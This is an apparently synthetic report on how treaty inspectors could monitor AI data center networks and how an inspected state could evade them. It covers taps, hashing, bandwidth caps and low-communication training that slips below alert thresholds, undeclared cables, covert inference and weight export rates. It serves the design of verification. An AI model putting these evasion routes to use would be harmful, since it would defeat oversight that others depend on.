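# How a host state could evade treaty monitoring of data center networks, and which capture points resist it

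## Treaty monitoring of data center networks and what the host controls

Treaty monitoring of data center networks is a proposed way to check whether a state is keeping an international agreement on artificial intelligence. The largest AI models are trained and run in data centers on thousands of specialised chips, mostly GPUs. Chips that share a job exchange data with one another, and users send instructions in and take results out. Under such an agreement, a state would allow instruments on the cables that carry this data. The instruments would copy, count or limit the traffic, and a rival state or an international body would compare the records with what the owner of the chips had declared. However, the inspected state owns the building, the cables and the machines at both ends of each cable, so the reliability of the records depends on how hard it is to bypass the instruments or feed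 them false data.

No treaty on monitoring data center networks is in force as of late 2026, and the published designs treat one as hypothetical. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that rules on data center computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

### What the monitoring has to prove

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four subgoals. For the uses of AI chips that a state declares, verifiers check that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and that they have the properties the agreement requires. For undeclared uses, they check that the state can account for all use of its known data centers and that it has no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of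 chips. The paper covers large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips in use for months.

Network monitoring applies mainly to the third subgoal, the full use of known data centers. It cannot help find a secret facility, because no one can put instruments on a network they do not know about. Within a known facility, the claim to prove is that, apart from the declared work, the chips trained no model and ran no inference (the use of a finished model to produce answers).

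Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes the procedure in four steps. First, the inspected state declares how it uses its chips, including code, data and models. Second, devices called taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves the computing equipment by cable. Third, the tap hardware turns this traffic into a compact log that neither side can alter. Finally, the inspectors pick entries from the log and check whether the declared work explains them, since unexplained traffic would indicate a violation.

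Some proposals cap the traffic instead of recording it. Large training runs need high bandwidth between clusters of chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements about AI Development*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists limits on that bandwidth as one way to restrict such runs. It also warns that such indirect methods are hard to defend against a determined cheater, especially as distributed training improves.

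A ban on large training runs is probably easier to check than a ban on certain uses of a permitted model. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a later working paper by the same researcher, Cankaya, describes the secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to detect. The weights are already in the machine legitimately, so only the requests and answers differ from lawful use. Cankaya argues that a system able to catch this could also catch secret training and the use of unapproved models.

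### Host, verifier and covert adversary

The host is the inspected state, together with the operators under its control; many papers call it the Prover. The verifier is the state or body that checks whether the host keeps the agreement. Under a reciprocal treaty, each state would be both. Cankaya's working paper assumes the worst case, in which each is a government working with all its domestic companies and has the most advanced offensive cyber capability in the world. It also assumes that the host wants to break the rules in secret and that the verifier wants to steal the host's model weights, code and data. The verifier's motive shapes the designs as much as the host's, because it rules out simply sending all the traffic to the verifier.

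A host that signs a treaty and then cheats on it is what the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary: it accepts monitoring and cheats only where it expects not to be caught. The prospect of detection deters such a party when

*q* × *C* > *G*,

where *q* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain from cheating. If exposure would cost the host twenty times what the violation is worth, any detection probability above 5% is enough.

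The host has to avoid detection every time, whereas an ordinary hacker can try a thousand attacks, fail 999 times and keep the one that worked. Suppose each covert act carries an independent 1% chance of discovery. The probability of escaping *n* times in a row is 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls to about 5% after 300 acts, and months of secret computing would involve far more acts than that. Most of the designs therefore rely on random samples, because a verifier who can check only a small fraction of the traffic may still catch a host that cheats persistently.

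The arithmetic assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching the host. But as Cankaya concedes, the host can build a replica of the monitoring equipment and rehearse in private. A trick that deceives the equipment in every rehearsal will probably also work every time it is used for real, so repeated checks would add little chance of detection. Cankaya proposes layering several different mechanisms so that the host would have to defeat all of them at once on each attempt. This makes evasion harder, but nobody has measured by how much.

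Ambiguity also weakens deterrence. A record may fail to match because of cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray or a bug in the checking software. If the host can dismiss anomalies as malfunctions, *q* in the formula shrinks to the probability of *attributable* detection, but false alarms will destroy the agreement if the verifier treats each glitch as a breach. Cankaya wants tests to establish the normal rate of faults, and a pre-agreed procedure of increasing disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice. Open refusal is simpler to handle because, as Baker and colleagues point out, a treaty could presume a violation when a party declines to cooperate, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

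### The networks of an AI data center

An AI data center contains several networks. A capture point is any place on one of them where the verifier copies, counts or limits traffic. Engineers call traffic between the data center and the outside world north-south traffic, and traffic among the machines inside it east-west traffic. This report refers to north-south traffic as edge traffic.

An edge tap sits on the few fiber uplinks that connect a data center's servers to the outside. User requests, answers, administrators' logins, file uploads and diagnostics all pass through these uplinks, so the tap captures the material that is easiest to interpret, such as prompts, training scripts and outputs. Cankaya argues that perfect capture here would, in principle, make every other tap unnecessary, because whoever uses the chips has to get instructions in and results out. Encryption is often not an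 obstacle, because providers usually decrypt user traffic before it reaches the data center. Where they do not, the host can hand over the keys later, unless the keys exist only inside a sealed area of a chip that the host cannot read. The edge tap misses everything the machines exchange among themselves, and it captures all outside traffic only if the facility has no other outside connection.

Servers use the **storage network** to load datasets and model weights and to save checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model in training. Taps on this network record which data and models a job used, so they can expose an undeclared model as it is loaded. They cannot expose extra use of a declared model that the servers have already loaded. They also miss reads from drives inside the servers, because those reads do not cross the storage network. AMD's *Reference Cluster Design Architecture* (2025),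 a template for clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 GPUs, specifies at least 1.6 terabytes of local storage in addition to its shared storage systems.

The **scale-out network** is the switched network, usually on optical fiber, that joins servers or pods of AI chips. A pod is a group of racks that the operator installs and connects as one unit. When many pods train one model together, each computes corrections to the model (gradients) from its own share of the data, and the pods combine them over this network at every step. The captured traffic is raw numbers with no readable meaning, but there are so many of them that even a fragment is enough to identify the computation it came from. A tap captures only traffic that passes through its own tier of the network or a higher one. Google's pods can hold more than 9,000 chips, and Cankaya notes that an entire frontier training run could take place inside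 one, where a tap on the links between pods would miss it.

The **scale-up interconnect** joins the chips of one server, rack or pod with much faster links, so that they can work almost as a single processor. Many of these links are copper, so an optical splitter cannot tap them.

**The management network.** Operators also keep a slow, separate network connected to a small service processor in each server, which they use for restarts, repairs and firmware updates when the main system is off. Cankaya leaves this network out of his diagrams for simplicity, but a verifier would have to include it, because it reaches every machine and any line from it to the outside would be an edge link that needs its own tap.

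These divisions are less clear in practice. Some operators run storage and ordinary server traffic through shared switches, while others keep them apart. Physical separation helps the verifier because a wire's location is then evidence of what it carries. On a shared wire, the only labels are packet headers, which the host's own software writes.

### An example pod

The running example is a commercial cluster, made by Supermicro, that Cankaya uses for his estimates. It has 32 servers with eight Nvidia H100 or H200 GPUs each, for a total of 256. xAI built its Colossus 1 data center from about 800 of these clusters.

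Cankaya estimates the edge traffic from throughput figures published by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. If six of the servers process prompts and 26 generate answers, the pod produces about 385,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. In a common streaming format, each token travels in a wrapper of roughly 250 bytes, so the output is 96 megabytes per second, or about 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Incoming prompts add under 2 megabytes per second. A cheap network card could handle all of this traffic.

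The other side of the pod connects to the scale-out network through 256 links of 400 Gb/s each. Counting both directions, their combined capacity is 204.8 terabits per second, about 266,000 times the inference output at the edge. This gap explains most of the design choices in the field, because the verifier can record all traffic at the edge but only a sample of the traffic between pods.

The 0.77 Gb/s figure, which Cankaya calls a minimum, is for a pod that only answers text requests at full load. He says he had no data on the real mix of traffic at a data center's edge. His cost estimate allows for a hundred times that rate.

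### Passive and active taps

A passive tap is an optical splitter. Its two fused glass fibers divert a fixed part of the light to a monitoring receiver and let the rest continue. It has no electronics, adds no noticeable delay and cannot alter the data. Both parties can inspect it under a microscope, which makes it one of the few components that rival states might both accept.

A splitter that diverts 10% of the light to a monitor weakens the live link by about half a decibel, and modern links have little signal to spare. Measurements from Meta's data centers show a long tail of connections that already run on weak signals, so Cankaya expects even half a decibel of loss to raise the failure rate across a large fleet. A 5% splitter weakens the link less but gives the monitor half as much light to read. Single-mode fiber, which has a narrow core, tolerates splitting, but multimode fiber, the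 cheaper kind common on short runs inside pods, mostly does not, because its margins are thinner and no suitable amplifier exists for its wavelength. Converting one tier of the network to tappable optics would cost about 0.1% of the data center's price if the buyer specified it at purchase, and about 1% as a full retrofit.

An active tap sits in the line, receives the traffic and sends it on, so it can change the traffic, which the verifier sometimes wants. The tap can send data out at regular intervals to erase signals hidden in timing, and rewrite packet headers to remove spare fields that could carry a message. Engineers call such a device an active warden. It also adds delay, which is harmless at the edge, where a user already waits 10 to 100 milliseconds for each token, but much more damaging between chips in the middle of a calculation. If the tap on a pod's uplink fails, the pod is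 cut off, and Cankaya puts the revenue of a busy pod at around $100,000 a day.

Whichever type of tap the parties choose, the host must accept the verifier's electronics inside its own facility, but it can use splitters to check them. With one splitter before an active tap and another after it, the host can confirm that the device changes only what the parties agreed. A third splitter, on the line to the verifier, gives the host a copy of every bit the verifier receives. Neither side then has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya regards this arrangement as the fastest route to deployment, since rival states have no chip supply chain that both would accept.

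### Hash commitments

The verifier needs evidence the host cannot later alter, but the host refuses to hand over its data. A hash commitment meets both constraints. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same one. The tap computes fingerprints of the traffic and sends only these to the verifier, while the host keeps the traffic. If the verifier later challenges a fingerprint, the host must produce the matching data inside a closed checking facility that reports little more than a verdict. The host fails the challenge if it does not produce the data or if the data yields a different fingerprint.

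*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies this to all wires that carry information between a cluster and the outside world. According to its longer abstract, the goal is to make it infeasible to covertly export the results of undisclosed work through those wires.

A fingerprint can be reproduced only if every bit of the hashed data has been stored, but operators do not normally keep packet headers, which often contain random values. The taps therefore have to hash only the contents of the packets, or someone has to store the headers as well, which by Cankaya's estimate roughly triples the storage the verifier needs. The boundaries between hashed stretches must also be set so that no fingerprint covers just one short, predictable message. Otherwise the verifier could hash likely messages until one matched and so read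 the host's traffic. Speed is not much of a problem, since twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit can process about 410 Gb/s and, with the logic that reads packet headers, take up less than a quarter of a mid-range programmable chip.

A hash proves what data crossed a wire, but not that the data came from the declared work. The verifier would check that by replay, which means rerunning a sample of the declared computations.

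### What the capture points would cost

Cankaya's estimates for a data center of such pods are as follows.

| Capture point | Method | Traffic in the example pod | Share of data center cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | Active taps, all traffic | About 0.77 Gb/s of inference output | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Passive taps, hashes of all traffic | 128 ports of 200 Gb/s, rarely busy | About 0.3–0.5% |
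| Scale-out network and other optical links between chips | Passive taps, random samples | 256 scale-out links of 400 Gb/s | About 0.2–1.5%, depending on the tier |
| Scale-up interconnect on copper | Modified switches or signal repeaters | Varies with the hardware | No estimate |

The edge figure is the most robust of these. For 200,000 GPUs, with traffic a hundred times the calculated minimum, Cankaya estimates about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, which together cost $885,000, compared with roughly $9.3 billion for Colossus 1.

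The storage figure is less settled. An appendix to the same research note gives 0.6–0.75%, and the difference seems to lie in the fiber. The parts listed in the appendix cost $35,000–$60,000 for a $12 million pod, or 0.3–0.5%. Replacing unsuitable transceivers adds about $40,000. The appendix presents 0.6–0.75% as the cost without replacement, but that range fits only if replacement is included.

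The low end of the cost range assumes a splitter on each of the 256 scale-out links and an optical switch that connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a single processor. The host therefore cannot predict which link is being monitored. This setup costs about $25,000 per pod and records around 0.01% of the traffic.

All these figures cover only materials. They leave out the physical security needed to stop the host from running a cable around the taps, and for the edge this omission probably matters more than any error in the estimate. A tap that costs a ten-thousandth as much as the building gives assurance only if guards, sensors and inspections establish that data can leave only through the tapped fibers. No one has published a cost for those measures.

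### How far the hardware has come

Most of the components are on the market. Stock exchanges use programmable taps to produce timestamped records that hold up in legal disputes, and the German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses 60 of them in Frankfurt. This is a useful precedent for speed and reliability but less so for security, because the exchange owns the building that houses its taps.

The work needed for treaty use is still at the laboratory stage. According to Cankaya's working paper, the engineering firm Amodo Design is comparing tap technologies and testing whether passive splitting works at the signalling rates of current and upcoming data center links. The results will determine whether taps on the storage and scale-out networks are practical soon. The most advanced active warden Cankaya knows of is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University built on a reprogrammed network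 switch. Its design assumes that one party trusts the device. Nobody has yet built a warden directly into the circuits of a programmable chip, the form he thinks a treaty would need. In his April 2026 research note, he calls for a small first demonstration, limited to inference, and expects off-the-shelf parts to suffice.

Amodo also keeps a public status report on verification technology. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, that report grades both the assurance that taps are correctly in place and the physical security around them as "not on track", while the underlying algorithms have advanced considerably. The two lagging areas are the ones where the host has the most freedom.

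### What the host controls

The host knows the building's ducts, walls and power feeds, and its technicians lay the cables. It configures the switches and so decides which path a packet takes. It can replace the firmware in servers, switches and network cards, including the code that reports how much traffic has passed. It sets the schedule, so it knows where each job runs and when a link will be down for maintenance. It also writes the declarations that the verifier compares with everything else.

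To counter this, Cankaya's working paper would give the verifier physical rights at the data center. Inspectors or sensors would continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, how the taps are wired, whether the servers emit suspicious radio signals or sounds, and what happens along the outer perimeter. The parties would inspect optical parts at random, and neither would trust a chip it did not make, even after inspection. Cankaya lists two open questions, which are how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

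A host with this much freedom has many ways to cheat and needs only one to work. If the gain and the penalty are the same for each, the condition for deterrence implies that the host should choose the one with the lowest probability of detection. We call this the weakest-check principle. A monitoring system therefore deters cheating only as well as its weakest point does. If taps at the edge would catch 99% of violations but those through an unguarded duct would be detected only 2% of the time, the host would use the duct, and better edge taps would not improve deterrence.

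Overlapping checks make evasion harder. If two independent checks would catch a violation 30% and 40% of the time, together they would catch it 58% of the time. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, failure at any one subgoal is enough to let a state cheat, but the six layers of verification are meant to overlap. These layers are network taps, security features in the chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure have made substantial progress.

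The host gains more from some evasion routes than from others. A hidden channel that carries a few hundred bits per second is useless to a host that needs to move gradients between pods, but it may be enough for one that wants a short answer from a model already in place. Which check is weakest therefore depends on how much data the violation has to move.

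## How much hidden communication a violation needs

The table shows roughly how much data a host state would have to move to commit different violations. It assumes a 671-billion-parameter model and ten-second training steps. The two rows on a cluster's answers also assume 100,000 GPUs.

| Violation | Sustained rate that must stay hidden |
|---|---|
| Train across pods, with an exchange at every step | 1.07 Tb/s each way |
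| Train across pods, with an exchange every 500 steps | 2.1 Gb/s each way |
| The same, with each exchange compressed 150 times | 14 Mb/s each way |
| Export 0.1% of a cluster's answers | 1.6–3.2 Mb/s |
| Copy the model's weights out within a year | 340 kbit/s |
| Export 0.01% of a cluster's answers | 160–320 kbit/s |
| Export one answer of 1,000 tokens within five minutes | 50–100 bit/s |

Some proposals state limits in bits and others in bytes. A byte is eight bits, so a limit of 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) allows eight times as much data as a limit of 1 megabit per second (Mb/s).

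### One exchange of gradients

When several groups of chips train one model, each group holds a full copy of it, and after every step the groups exchange and average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. This exchange is called gradient synchronization. A gradient contains one correction for every parameter, so the size of the exchange depends on the number of parameters, not on how much text the groups process.

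In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is 1.342 terabytes (TB). At each step, every group sends that much and receives an averaged set of the same size. If a step takes ten seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, the traffic is about 134 gigabytes per second (GB/s) in each direction, enough to fill nearly three 400 Gb/s fibers.

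Sending 1.342 TB takes about 27 seconds over one such fiber, 15.5 days at 1 MB/s, and 68 years at 5 kbit/s. Even with the fiber, a 27-second exchange after every ten-second step would make training take almost four times as long as on the normal network. A slow hidden channel therefore cannot support ordinary training, and a host that relied on undeclared fibers would need several for each group of chips.

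### Exchanging less often

The margin shrinks if the groups exchange less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes training several copies of the model in parallel and synchronizing them only every *H* steps. Each copy ideally runs on chips connected by fast links. At each synchronization, each group calculates how far its copy has moved from the last shared version, and the groups average these differences to update the shared model. The difference, called a pseudo-gradient, has as many entries as an ordinary gradient, so the whole saving comes from synchronizing less often. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source implementation, reports up to 500 times less communication.

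With *H* = 500 and ten-second steps, the groups exchange data once every 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes. Sending 1.342 TB evenly over that time requires only about 2.1 Gb/s in each direction, roughly half a percent of the capacity of one 400 Gb/s fiber. A host with one undeclared fiber per group could instead pause training for 27 seconds every 83 minutes to send the data all at once, losing about half a percent of its training time.

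This calculation makes evasion look easier than it is in one respect, because it assumes that infrequent exchange doesn't impair training. The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the averaged model learns less from the same amount of computing. As Scher and Thiergart recount in the full MIRI report of 2024, the first DiLoCo experiments matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model of only 150 million parameters. At 1.1 billion parameters, OpenDiLoCo did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500.

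Larger models seem to tolerate the delay better. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models the share of computing that remains effective as

1 − *α* log₁₀(*H*),

where *α* falls as the model grows. For 250 billion parameters, *α* is about 0.05, so 50 steps between exchanges leave about 91% of the computing effective, and by the same formula 500 steps would leave about 87%. The number of copies usually matters more. Averaging many copies that have learned from different text can cancel out part of what each has learned, and in Rahman's scenarios this factor alone leaves between 15% and 90% of the computing effective.

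In another respect, the calculation overstates what the host needs, because it assumes that the groups send every number in full. Compression methods send only the most important part of each update, store the rest locally and add it to the next one. Rahman cites Covenant-72B, a model of 72.7 billion parameters trained over the internet, whose developers compressed their exchanges by a factor of 146 with negligible loss of quality. Rahman's simulator now assumes a factor of 150 by default. In the 671-billion-parameter example, that cuts the required rate from 2.1 Gb/s to about 14 Mb/s, and the time for one exchange at 1 MB/s from 15.5 days to two and a half hours. Nobody has shown that a model of that size can be trained with this much compression and 500 steps between exchanges, so 14 Mb/s is better treated as a cautious planning figure for the verifier than as a demonstrated capability.

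The average rate also matters only if the chips can keep working while the data moves. In the original DiLoCo, they wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) splits the model into fragments, synchronizes them in turn and continues training during each transfer. In its simulations, only methods that overlap communication with computation keep the chips busy 100% of the time. With overlap, larger models can train with less bandwidth, because each step takes longer, leaving more time for the transfer. Low-communication training therefore need not appear to a verifier as a series of large bursts.

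The newest variant, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), no longer requires the copies to keep pace with one another. According to Rahman, it combines updates once enough groups have reported, weights each update by the work behind it, and tolerates partial hardware failures and mixed chip types. A hidden link that sometimes fails would probably hinder such a run less than it would hinder one in which every group has to wait for the slowest.

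### Caps on bandwidth between pods

In a 2024 RAND working paper, Kulp and colleagues proposed a limit on communication between groups of chips, which they called Fixed Set. A small set of chips would communicate with each other at high speed but could not easily be networked with chips outside the set. The limit would be built into the chips. Rahman notes that current hardware has no such mechanism and that chips without suitable firmware cannot acquire it later, so the limit would leave much of the installed stock uncovered for years.

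Scher and Thiergart put the limit in the networking equipment instead, so it can be retrofitted. A physical switch on each pod would set its outside connection to either normal or very low speed, and cameras and inspectors would check the switch's position. The verifier would need access to the building but would not need to see the host's weights, code or data.

The paper's example is Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on pods of 128 H100 GPUs. The model's gradients total about 812 gigabytes (GB), so exchanging them every 6.2 seconds requires each pod to send and receive 131 GB/s. For inference, the paper scales up a published figure of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs to 40,000 per pod. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second (KB/s), about 1.5 million times less than training needs.

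Scher and Thiergart then account for low-communication training. They assume the host exchanges data 100 times less often and compresses each exchange by a factor of 100, which reduces the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 MB/s. To slow even this training about a hundredfold, they suggest a cap of 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction. They offer this cap as an illustration and expect any real limit to need changing as training methods improve.

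The margin between lawful inference and covert training has since narrowed. Cankaya's example pod produces 385,000 tokens per second, which needs about 6 Mb/s at two bytes per token without the streaming wrappers, six times the suggested cap. The compressed training exchange every 500 steps needs about 14 Mb/s, so a cap of 1 Mb/s would slow it roughly 14 times rather than 100 times. On these figures, covert training needs little more than twice the bandwidth of lawful inference, down from more than a million times. Encoding the tokens more compactly would widen the gap again. Scher and Thiergart think that less than one bit per token is likely achievable, and at one bit the example pod's output would need under 0.4 Mb/s, about 37 times less than the training run. A cap therefore still looks workable, but only if operators send text between pods in a compact form and the treaty sets the limit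 for each type of job.

The cap needs exceptions for loading models, because at 1 Mb/s Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to reach the chips' memory. Scher and Thiergart would let the switch open at full speed occasionally, for example once every 48 hours. A host could try to exchange gradients during those openings, but there would be 17,280 ten-second steps between exchanges, compared with 500 in the DiLoCo experiments, and the copies would probably drift too far apart for averaging to help much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that loading a model requires data to move in only one direction, whereas exchanging gradients requires both. Equipment that opened only the inward direction would therefore close this loophole.

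The host could also divide a single model among the pods, with some layers in each. The pods would then exchange only the intermediate results for each token as it passes from layer to layer, rather than gradients for the whole model. Scher and Thiergart consider a host that claims to run inference on 128 pods but trains one very deep model across them. Even if each token carries only 5,000 numbers between pods, a narrow design for such a model, the cap allows 12.5 tokens per second. Compression and other tricks might raise this a hundredfold to 1,250, which is still about 2,000 times slower than the training of Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and Thiergart warn that sparser model designs could compress the intermediate results much further.

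### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on real hardware and published their results in July 2026. They connected two Microsoft Azure cloud servers, each with two Nvidia A100 GPUs, by a single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A small monitoring program on each server read the network counters, and a database collected a sample every 15 seconds. The program runs on the host's own machines, so the host could falsify the readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that Amodo Design has separately prototyped a limiter for individual server trays, which runs on programmable network cards.

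The violating jobs were two ordinary training runs. One fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on web text for 400 steps. The other trained a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. Both runs split the model's parameters across the four GPUs, so the servers had to gather parameters and combine gradients throughout each step. Averaged traffic between the servers reached 2–3 GB/s, although another graph in the same report shows about 1 GB/s for training. Text inference averaged around 10 kB/s, at least 100,000 times less than training.

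Sarbakysh and Moskvin also ran an image model and a video model, because lawful image and video generation might have weakened this contrast by sending much larger files than text. At one request every two seconds, image generation peaked at about 700 KB/s, while text stayed far below that. Video produced less traffic than images because each clip needs much more computing. All three stayed under 1 MB/s once the models had loaded, but a somewhat busier image server might exceed that rate.

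The adversarial test used DiLoCo to train Llama 3.1 8B, with the servers exchanging data every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB in a baseline run to about 100 GB. Instead of a steady 2 GB/s, the link was silent except for occasional spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s. The monitor still raised an alert, because the spikes were thousands of times higher than text inference traffic and lasted long enough to register. It was set to flag sustained traffic above 1 MB/s or more than 2 GB in an hour.

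The result is good evidence that monitoring would catch a careless violator. This host used plain DiLoCo and sent every exchange uncompressed, as fast as the link allowed. A host that compressed its exchanges and spread them over time would produce no such spikes, so detection would depend more on the hourly volume rule. For the 671-billion-parameter model, an exchange compressed 150-fold is still about 9 GB. Sending one every 83 minutes averages about 6.4 GB an hour, three times the alert level. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a compressed exchange would be about 0.1 GB and could stay below the alert level. The volume rule therefore works best against the training of very large models, which is also what most proposed agreements would restrict.

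A hard limit would have to be stricter than 1 MB/s, because that rate would slow the compressed run on the 671-billion-parameter model less than twofold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin argue that 1 MB/s would stop their violating runs from finishing in a reasonable time, which is true for uncompressed exchanges. However, they also estimate that lawful use of DeepSeek-R1 on a node of 72 GPUs takes about 1.4 MB/s, which is already above that limit. They describe their thresholds as specific to their models and cluster, and suggest that the parties start from 1–10 Mb/s and negotiate exceptions.

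The 15-second samples are another weakness, because a short burst can fall between two of them and escape the rate rule. The burst still counts toward the hourly total. Finer measurement would need custom equipment. A hard limit avoids this problem because it restricts traffic whether or not anyone samples it.

The test setup was also far from realistic. Production systems spread a model over dozens of GPUs and combine several ways of dividing the work, while every model in the test fit on one or two GPUs. The GPUs inside each server communicated about 20 times more slowly than those in a well-equipped training server. The monitor covered only the links that the experiment used, not the management network. The test left out experimental research jobs, which account for much of the real use of AI chips, and non-AI work such as weather simulation.

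Sarbakysh and Moskvin also leave two common kinds of training to future work. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend most of their time generating answers and a small part of it updating the model according to how good the answers were. A bandwidth cap between pods does not affect the generation. In LoRA, the developer trains a small set of additional weights and keeps the rest of the model fixed. If the added weights amounted to 1% of the 671-billion-parameter model, an uncompressed exchange would shrink from 1.342 TB to about 13 GB. Scher and Thiergart have a related worry that developers may come to spend most of their training budget on generating synthetic data with existing models, which uses the network in the same way as inference. Until someone tests these cases, bandwidth caps are credible mainly against pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy phase of building a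 model, and only where the run is too large for a single pod.

### How little bandwidth a large run could use

Rahman's simulator study, published in May 2026, models larger training runs than anyone has yet attempted with these methods. It assumes a developer that is evading chip registration rather than instruments in a declared data center. The developer spreads its chips across many small sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100 GPUs, links them by ordinary internet connections, and trains for up to two years. For each connection speed, the simulator searches for the cheapest hardware that reaches 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers.

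| Bandwidth per site | Sites needed | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | $12.9 million |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | $18.6 million |
| 100 Mb/s | 34 | $30.7 million |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | $118.6 million |
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | $2.79 billion |

At 100 Mb/s, the developer pays about three times as much as it would for a single cluster, which a state could easily afford. The cost rises more than twentyfold as bandwidth falls from 30 to 10 Mb/s. Part of that increase buys a better model, because the 10 Mb/s configuration splits a larger model between pairs of sites and wastes less computing on overtraining a small one. Still, the table suggests that a verifier who kept hidden communication below about 10 Mb/s per site would make this kind of training very expensive. The threshold may differ for pods in a data center, because they hold larger models and need fewer copies but also finish each step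 sooner.

These numbers are extrapolated far beyond the published evidence. Covenant-72B, the largest published run of the DiLoCo type, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of the target in the table. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing, so slow connections did not delay it much. But the simulator takes its main efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, and applies them to up to 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ operations. The simulator also assumes that the developer has enough high-quality text and that all sites finish each round at the same time.

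Rahman advises against capping the bandwidth of internet connections and rates such caps as weak against states. No authority could enforce them on every household and office where a few servers might sit. This objection does not apply inside a known data center, where the verifier can inspect each link. Rahman also concludes that small sites could exceed 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 Mb/s of traffic each. That rate applies inside data centers too, so a monitoring system for large training runs should look for hidden channels of a few tens of megabits per second.

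### Moving a model

A host may also want to bring an undeclared model into a monitored data center, or take out one that it trained there. This is a single transfer, so the total amount of data matters more than the speed. The uncompressed weights of the 671-billion-parameter model are the same size as one set of its gradients, 1.342 TB, and a channel of 340 kbit/s would carry them in a year. Scher and Thiergart point out that a bandwidth limit can be adequate for one purpose and useless for the other. If the limit makes each exchange of gradients take ten hours, training across pods may no longer be worthwhile, but the model's weights could still leave the building in ten hours.

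Scher and Thiergart also report preliminary findings that weights could probably be compressed to about one bit per parameter if the recipient retrains the model afterwards to repair the damage. The same model would then be 84 GB, and could be moved in a year at about 21 kbit/s. This is less attractive to a host that wants to use the model quickly, because it would have to retrain the model first.

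### Covert inference

A host that uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose only has to get its questions in and the answers out. Cankaya estimates the outward data rate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that produces about 100 million tokens per second. To export 0.1% of the output, the host has to hide 100,000 tokens per second, which takes 1.6–3.2 Mbit/s with an efficient code of 16 to 32 bits per token. Exporting 0.01% takes 160–320 kbit/s.

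Cankaya calls these percentages somewhat arbitrary. The lower one is a ten-thousandth of the cluster's output, which is what ten GPUs produce. A host that wanted only that much secret inference, and had a copy of the model, could run it on a few servers elsewhere. It would not have to register ten GPUs under even the most restrictive proposal that Rahman found, which sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s. For bulk uses such as a secret service for many users or the production of training data, 160 kbit/s is therefore a strict standard, and a verifier who met it would rule out most sizable violations.

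Limiting bandwidth offers less protection when the host wants only a few valuable answers. A model can reason at length inside the data center, and only its short conclusion has to leave. An answer of 1,000 tokens is 16,000 to 32,000 bits, which a channel of 100 bit/s carries in about three to five minutes, even if a thousand GPUs worked on the answer for a day. No practical bandwidth limit would prevent that, so the verifier would have to detect the computation itself, for example by noticing that the chips were busy with work that the host's declarations do not explain.

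## Undeclared cables beside the monitored ones

The simplest way to avoid a tap is to connect the chips with a cable that has no tap on it. A tap reads only the light in its own fiber, so taps on the declared links would miss traffic on an extra cable, whether they record all the traffic on their own links or 0.01% of it. Their logs would be accurate but omit the secret traffic. A bandwidth cap fails in the same way, because a limiter on a pod's declared uplink does not slow a second uplink.

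Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if a host misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges will expose it with 96% probability, however much traffic there is. This calculation covers only traffic that passes through the tap. Their design for the edge assumes that data can leave the building only through the tapped gateway. Ensuring this requires physical monitoring, which they leave to others. To catch an undeclared cable, the verifier has to find it or notice its effects on the chips.

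### What an undeclared link needs

An undeclared cable needs a port at each end. The host can use a spare port or add a network adapter inside a server. A cable in a port that should be empty is visible from outside the machine. An added adapter stays hidden until someone opens or scans the server, but it takes up a slot and draws power. If the host unplugs a declared cable to reuse its port, the tap on that cable loses its signal. An optical link also needs a transceiver at each end to convert electrical signals into light. Inspectors can count the transceivers and compare the total with purchase records.

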